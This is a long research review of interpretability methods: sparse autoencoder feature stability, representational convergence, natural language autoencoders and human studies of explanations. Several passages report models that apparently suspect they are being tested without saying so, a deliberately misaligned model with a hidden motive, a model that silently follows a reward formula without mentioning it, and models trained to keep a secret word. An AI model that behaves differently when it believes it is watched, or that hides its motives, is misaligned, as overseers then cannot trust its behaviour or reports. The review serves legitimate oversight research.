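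Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. That figure depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their approach, reports both a loose count and a strict one. The strict count includes a feature only if the direction it adds to the sum and the pattern that switches it on both match.

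Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. These are some of their figures for the same layer of GPT-2. (JumpReLU autoencoders learn a minimum strength for each feature and treat anything below it as zero.)

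| Type | Features active at once | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The classic penalty gives the most repeatable features and the least accurate reconstruction. A researcher who wants a dictionary that covers nearly everything in the activations must generally accept more features that another run wouldn't find, although JumpReLU does better on this than TopK.

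Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model than Llama, using three seeds. With 64 features active at once, 64% of the features had a match in both other dictionaries. The figure was 56% with 128 active and 3% with 256. Most of the features in that last dictionary were rarely active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

These figures may make the method look better than it is, because both teams gave every autoencoder the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Still, the matches seem real. In the two better dictionaries, matched features were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

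Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single dictionary which features would recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their formula gave the stable one the higher score 87% of the time. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable because every autoencoder would have to find them.

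The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. In GPT-2 they were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Their labels were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features, which more often described phrases or broader groups of meanings. The language model GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable, using only its label.

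Repeated training also detects the failure that labels do not reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied it to the GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable.

Leask and co-authors found in 2025 that features also change with the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for numbers, while a larger one has separate features for years, prices and page numbers. They also found that researchers can merge features across dictionaries, and concluded that autoencoders don't find a network's basic units. I don't think that makes the labels false, because "number" and "year" can both be true of the same activation. But it means the number of concepts researchers count in a network depends partly on the dictionary they chose to train.

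Groups of features are more reliable than single ones. Unstable features change from one autoencoder to the next, but as a group they seem to cover much the same set of directions, or subspace. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field with different pairs of axes, such as north and east or north-east and south-east.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether crowding many features into a few dimensions could make autoencoders unstable. They made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in many different directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed. The features they found in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed, though the plane itself was partly recognisable each time. This shows that crowding is enough to cause instability,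 but it doesn't show that crowding is the cause in GPT-2.

The more stable object is also harder to interpret. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and nobody can usefully label a space that large. For some purposes, a practical remedy is to pool features from several autoencoders and keep the ones that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way that reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries did.

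### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

Attaching human concepts to internal states would be much easier if capable networks all learned the same concepts. A label that fitted one network would then fit others, and if people had those concepts too, they would already have words for them. Sawant and Krejčí claim that if similar networks didn't develop similar circuits, the effort to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure". That seems too strong, because explaining one widely used model would be valuable even if the explanation fitted no other.

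One argument for convergence is based on the physical world rather than on networks. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same short summaries of the detail that does. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature.

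Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this has to happen. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a hidden variable of their own. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
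- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If X₁ and X₂ are the molecules in two distant parts of a container of gas in equilibrium, the temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can work out the temperature from either part, and once you know it, measuring one part doesn't help you predict the other.

If Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent and Bob's variable meets the mediation condition, then anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out Λ. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common has to go through Bob's variable, and Λ is part of what they have in common because it can be worked out from either one. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if Λ can be worked out from each one alone. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions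 in which the conditions and the translation are approximate.

This is a neat result, but many situations have no natural latent. The theorem also requires that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see, which people and networks often don't. It guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may not be simple. Recovering a concept from a network's activations could require a function as contrived as the alignment maps that matched untrained models.

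In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. They tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision network to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common. Better language models tended to get higher scores.

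Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenge part of the evidence for the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when their activations are unrelated. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score by chance becomes more likely. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled pairs could reach. For CKA, a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the inputs, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

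Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. They repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures, still comparing lists of ten neighbours, and the score for pictures and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models held up much better, at between 0.35 and 0.62. When they lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection, the score for pictures and text hardly changed.

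Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision network might pick out other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model might pick out captions about the same make. They also found that the newest language models no longer followed the upward trend when ability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

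Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found partial support for the trend. They suspected that Wikipedia's short, messy captions had obscured it. Across 21 language models, including fairly recent ones, the correlation between a model's ability and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66 with careful captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. The best scores between vision and language were still a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 pictures, so their result doesn't address Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail.

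Other recent work also suggests that the answer depends heavily on the measurement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that correcting for noise in the captions changes which models appear to agree best and how to interpret the trend with size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement and the advantage of larger vision models both weaken as the test requires a closer match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible kinds of agreement by strength. They argue that the hypothesis is about one of the stronger kinds, but that the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, one of the weaker kinds.

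This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to attach labels. Most capable networks probably have some counterpart to a broad concept such as "car", though they may not have one for a finer concept. But two networks can represent the same pictures as similar without sharing any individual features. Language models also learn from what people write, so they could learn human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural in Wentworth's sense. If so, there would be less reason to expect the match to continue in areas that people have written little about or understand less well than the model does.

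### What a reader could do with the labels

Even if the labels were all accurate and stable, a person who read them would still be far from understanding the network. Each of the main GPT-2 autoencoders has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active for each word or word fragment, so a 20-word sentence would have at least 1,280 active labels from a single layer. The labels also don't specify how the features combine. In Chalmers' example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" can both be active in systems that represent opposite instructions.

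Labels can be useful without giving anyone this kind of understanding. Munigety estimated the cost of using the name features as an alarm in a service that drafts replies to customers. Whoever operated the alarm wouldn't need to know how GPT-2 chooses a name. If 2% of replies contain an error, each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42, the expected cost is $8.96 per 1,000 replies, compared with $1,000 without an alarm. These figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

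Using the labels to predict the model's behavior is harder. Someone who had read the labels on Munigety's fifteen features would reasonably expect GPT-2 to start mixing up the names once those features were removed, and would be wrong about nearly every prompt. Neither Munigety nor Gerasimov and colleagues asked people to use the labels to predict what a model would do, and the detection scores came from language models.

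## Plain-language descriptions written by language models

A label such as "a person's name" describes one feature, but not how the features active at the same moment fit together. Several groups have therefore trained language models to write whole sentences about an activation. Anyone can read these sentences, but showing that they are faithful to the activation is harder, because the model that writes them is a large network that nobody fully understands.

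### Neuron descriptions and activation oracles

In 2023, Bills and co-authors at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons in GPT-2 and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on further text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* repeats a warning from Bills and co-authors that a description can score well even if it names something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Such a description may fail on different data.

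An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a whole activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers put a placeholder word in the oracle's prompt and add the activation to the oracle's internal state at that position. They then train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, if a hidden instruction told the model that produced the activation to discuss quantum mechanics, the oracle must identify that topic from the activation alone. Other training questions ask which words came just before or after the activation's position in the text.

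Researchers can train an oracle only where they know the right answers, and it answers only the questions they think to ask. A question can also suggest its answer. An oracle asked whether a model inferred that a user speaks Russian could guess "yes" without using any information from the activation.

### A round trip through English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model. The target is the model they want to understand, and it never changes. The verbaliser learns to turn the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn the text back into activations. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. One round trip has four steps:

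1. The researchers run the target on some text and record its activation h at one word, in one layer. In their main tests the layer was two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
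4. The researchers compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

Training reduces the average error. It adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly, as in ordinary training. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely in future. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

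1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even to be in English. Untrained copies of the target model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on example descriptions. To make these, they cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to produce the descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned, and scores rose to 0.6 to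 0.8. The target models were Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Some early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text, although the reconstruction score kept rising. A machine can therefore rebuild an activation from text that people can't understand. Accurate reconstruction could show that a person who reads the text understands the activation only if, at a minimum, the text is readable, its claims are true, and the person takes from them what the reconstructor takes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text and counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". But it also names wrong explanations as the method's most important limitation, so an explanation that is good by this definition may still be false.

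### What the descriptions revealed

Some of the descriptions clearly capture something that affects what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbaliser's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before Opus had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation. When the change was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, and some of the new lines were odd.

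In another test, a user asked for a random odd number while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and repeating the procedure made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the word the model then produced.

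The descriptions also gave researchers ideas they might not have had otherwise. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic has used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. It found them in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations. In a separate exercise, automated auditors tried to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the model's training data, they succeeded 12–15% of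 the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

One objection to all these methods is that the verbaliser might just reproduce the text the target was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of the positions tested, although the verbalisers had been trained on the original models, not the secret-keeping versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed a verbaliser the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

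A verbaliser might still guess the word from hints that the target had already given. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the word came up far more often at the very start of the target's reply than anywhere later.

### Mostly unsupported, yet informative

The descriptions contain many false claims. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a passage were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%, according to figures quoted in a July 2026 post, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.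 True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and don't rely on single statements.

This advice helps with claims about the passage, which a reader can also check against the passage. Researchers most want claims about the model's reasoning, but nobody has measured how often those are wrong.

Smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. The source text contradicted or didn't support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Unsupported claims aren't all false, but some claims were clearly wrong. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names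 instead.

A description can evidently get most of its details wrong and still narrow down what text the target was processing. Given only one of these same descriptions, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. It also answered simple questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79–86% accuracy.

When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences both increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between the reconstruction score and a combined index of the two faults ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. Anthropic's rate stayed flat, possibly because the models or the ways of counting differed. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind would make the descriptions more accurate.

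Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is how the method scores the reconstructor's guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that amounts to "horizontal" is useful because it rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average out to (0, 0), just as all four did, so the best single guess is no better and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and has it remove the blur. If the copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), "horizontal" identifies the activation as (1, 0), and the verbaliser is rewarded.

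The shares of contradicted or unsupported claims were as follows. Lek and colleagues had no released version for Apertus.

| Target model | Released autoencoder | Standard method, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative as before, although for two of the three models they became slightly worse at showing whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. This is progress, but most of the claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward, like the original, can favour an unsupported statement if it helps predict the activation.

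### Rebuilding an activation from false statements

The July post describes a more direct test of whether good reconstruction requires true text. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

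The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one. At the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the autoencoder that started from falsehoods were still implausible, meaning they didn't fit the text. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell during training, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

One reason may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when Claude made things up, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last word, scored 0.67. The other paragraphs are often the ones a person would find most interesting, but they may contribute very little to the reconstruction.

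Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 rounds of training. This happened because words that are the same for every activation can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. But a false statement that varies with the activation can help, so training does not push the verbaliser to drop it.

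These autoencoders were small and trained on little data. The one for Opus 4.6 produced plausible claims much more often but had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so in this comparison too, the score is a poor indicator of whether the claims are true.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score could guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The idea is that if a verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them, every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person reading the description would believe the opposite of the truth.

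Experiments have tested whether real autoencoders have such private conventions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, the reconstruction score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely largely on ordinary meaning. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two autoencoders, but it didn't account for the autoencoders' failures. So far, the false claims are a bigger problem than private conventions.

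### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a completely true description could fail as an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* considers a description with two parts: that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction worse, and neither would replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

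The paper applies the same distinction to Anthropic's question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Only the first shows how the activation helps the model get from Dallas to Austin, but the two descriptions would score equally if the reconstructor only needed to know that the state was Texas.

Editing the descriptions changed what Opus did. According to the paper, this happened because each edit changed the activation and the model responded to that change. This shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that the words capture its role. The activation could be a belief about rewards, but it could equally be a record of the instructions. The same doubt applies to the signs that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became less common when they made the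 tests more realistic. This would happen if the activation represented a suspicion, but also if it represented only the artificial style of the prompt.

This point about the reconstruction score seems right, and the Anthropic team largely agrees, since it treats the descriptions as hypotheses and checks them by other methods. The paper's more worrying point is that such checks are hardest where the descriptions would be most useful. Researchers could confirm the cause of the Russian replies by looking at the training data, but if a model were hiding a motive that nobody had planted, they would have no known answer to compare the description with.

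The paper suggests printing the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and marking the explanatory part as a hypothesis until it passes a test. To test it, researchers could edit only that part. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, they could add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether the model behaves as the claim implies. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges faithfulness claim by claim rather than by the whole description's score.

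### What a reader can recover

Some experiments measure what a reader learns from the description, without using a reconstructor, although the readers have mostly been other language models. Denamganaï had a model write a true account of a conversation and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. Another model, the judge, then read a description of the target's activation and ranked the accounts. A score of 0% means the description was no more useful than one from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The judge scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Replacing the descriptions with an activation oracle's answers gave a score of 19%.

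The descriptions were much better for recognising which of several conversations an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. Training rewards something close to this, but it never requires a description to rule out a similar false account.

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations showed things the model couldn't report itself, such as the native language of an essay's author or when a book was written. They asked Qwen the same questions in 32 wordings, giving it either the original text or descriptions of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording. For a model of this size, the descriptions can therefore contain usable knowledge that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal.

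Longer training didn't always make the descriptions more informative. Every measure improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the descriptions became better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing a book's period or the method the model used for a mathematics problem. Reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser has limited space and gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information useful to the reconstructor.

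They also tried rewarding true claims directly. In the last 50 rounds of training, a language model checked each description against the text and its likely continuation. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and did little harm to other measures, except the detection of concepts the researchers had planted in the activations. When they used this kind of reward from the beginning, the verbaliser learned to be vague. It described a passage about prizes at a Korean-language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university. The ordinary verbaliser had named the wrong university, so the vague description was safer but less informative.

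The descriptions were least helpful for explaining what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. They then tested whether a judge could tell this from the descriptions. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. They suspect the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

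Denamganaï's version of the test suggests that this isn't the only obstacle. A simple probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused an answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and co-authors, in which descriptions of this kind were no more help than the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Weld and Bansal set a similar standard of prediction for an intelligible model, which the descriptions did not meet.

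### Asking a model what a new word means

In an earlier paper, Hewitt and co-authors argued that people need new words for the concepts that networks use. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) teach such words to a language model and ask it to define them. Researchers can test a definition by what it makes the model do, which is closer to what a reader cares about than whether a machine can rebuild an activation.

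They added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word. They used 2,100 training examples, none of which defined the word. Each example had a question, a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new word, and a response with some chosen trait. In one case, every response was a single sentence.

The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, and separately put twelve open-ended questions to it about what such answers are like. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one long description. In what the researchers call plug-in evaluation, they put the synonym or the description in the new word's place and measured how far the answers moved towards the trait:

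(result − Gemma's usual result) / (result in the training examples − Gemma's usual result).

A score of 100% means that the answers showed the trait as strongly as the training examples did.

| Trait | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
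| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, so a model can often describe in English something it learned only from examples. Single synonyms did much worse, and their average depends heavily on one success, "statement" for single-sentence answers. The other six average only 15%.

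Hewitt and colleagues call some synonyms "machine-only" because they affect models in a way that their ordinary meaning doesn't explain. In an informal early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. A request for a lack recipe for tiramisu produced little more than a list of ingredients. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

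Other synonyms may reflect the word that training started from rather than the trait it taught. The researchers started each new word with the numbers of an existing word. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. A person who read either list would get a fair idea of the starting word but learn almost nothing about the trait.

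Long descriptions are easier to understand, but they can score highly without being accurate. The description of the new word for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the training examples. It was an instruction to be either enthusiastic and slightly confused or brief and unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but a person who had read the description would expect gibberish from the new word and might not be prepared for a fluent answer that contains a false fact.

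Plug-in evaluation measures behaviour directly but, like reconstruction, doesn't test whether people understand a description. Both methods give the text to a machine and base the score on what the machine does with it. "Lack" would pass as a moderately good description of a request for short answers, yet hardly anyone told that a model had received a request for "a lack answer" would predict a short one. Hewitt and colleagues didn't ask people to make such predictions.

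## Experiments on what human readers understand

A description that works on a language model, as "lack" did on Gemma, may mean nothing to a human reader. To find out what people understand, researchers need to test them on a task they can fail.

### Fair tests of prediction

In forward simulation, people study a model's answers to some inputs, with explanations, and then predict its answers to new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predict how the model would answer if that input were slightly changed. In other experiments, people try to notice when a model is wrong. Researchers can also describe two models and ask people which one they would use. If two wolf detectors have equal test scores but one relies on snow, a useful description should lead people to choose the other. The pneumonia researchers made a real choice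 of this kind when they rejected the more accurate network.

Prediction tests can make an explanation look better than it is. If a model is nearly always right, people can predict its answers by working out the right answers themselves, as they can for a network that adds modulo 113. Some explanations reveal the model's answer. People may also learn more from examples than from the explanations attached to them.

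Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to rule these problems out. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so a person who always gave the correct label would score only 50%. In the forward tests, people saw explanations for one set of inputs and predicted the model's outputs for another. They made predictions for the same examples before and after seeing the explanations. They also had to answer every question, since a method that covers only a few cases would otherwise have an advantage.

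### Explanations that rarely helped

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice with different material, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The tests were about networks that predicted either whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or, from a personal record, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

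Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of a few features (five in this study), such as words in a review. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the model will very probably give the same answer whenever a certain word is present. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by its most similar stored example, and shows people that example. A decision-boundary explanation lists small edits that would reverse the model's answer. The composite explanation combines all four.

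The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had the explanations. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the other two split the same answers by type of test.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy beforehand | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
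| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those from LIME on the income data and from the prototype method on counterfactual tests. Even those are weak evidence, because with twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one to pass by luck if no explanation helped. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate benefit. But it does rule out that these explanations made the models easy to predict. Combining four of them didn't produce a clear improvement either.

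One of the failures shows why a true explanation can be useless. The network rated a review positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor's whole explanation of the original rating was the word "bittersweet". The rule that this word made the review positive may have been correct, but it covered only reviews containing the word, and people had to predict the rating of a review without it. Only 7 of 13 people predicted the change after seeing one or another of the explanations.

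### A model that people could read in full

Those explanations covered one input at a time. A description of the whole model might work better, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a nearly ideal case in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Their model was a formula for the prices of New York apartments, not a neural network. The shortest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then adjusted the total by a constant. Another version used eight features but gave the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments in the experiment.

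The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who needed no expertise to take part. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone first practised on several apartments with known prices. In the first two experiments, they then guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

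People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions. The gap in average error was about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistics), which is large for an experiment of this kind. So a short, completely faithful description makes a model easier to predict. But the people who saw the formula relied on the model no more than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature version, although relying on it more would have helped them on ordinary apartments.

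The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was clearly too much. The formula contained all the information needed to spot this mistake, and the researchers had used it to design the test. Yet people who saw a formula corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, using the same conversion, and 0.3 in the second, where all prices were a tenth as high.

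In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they had heard of the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations. But when a message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference. They think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself, which fits the results, though the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

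Predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are evidently different skills. A person can predict the model's price just by applying its formula, but to see that the price is wrong, they also have to consider how much a third bathroom is worth to someone living alone.

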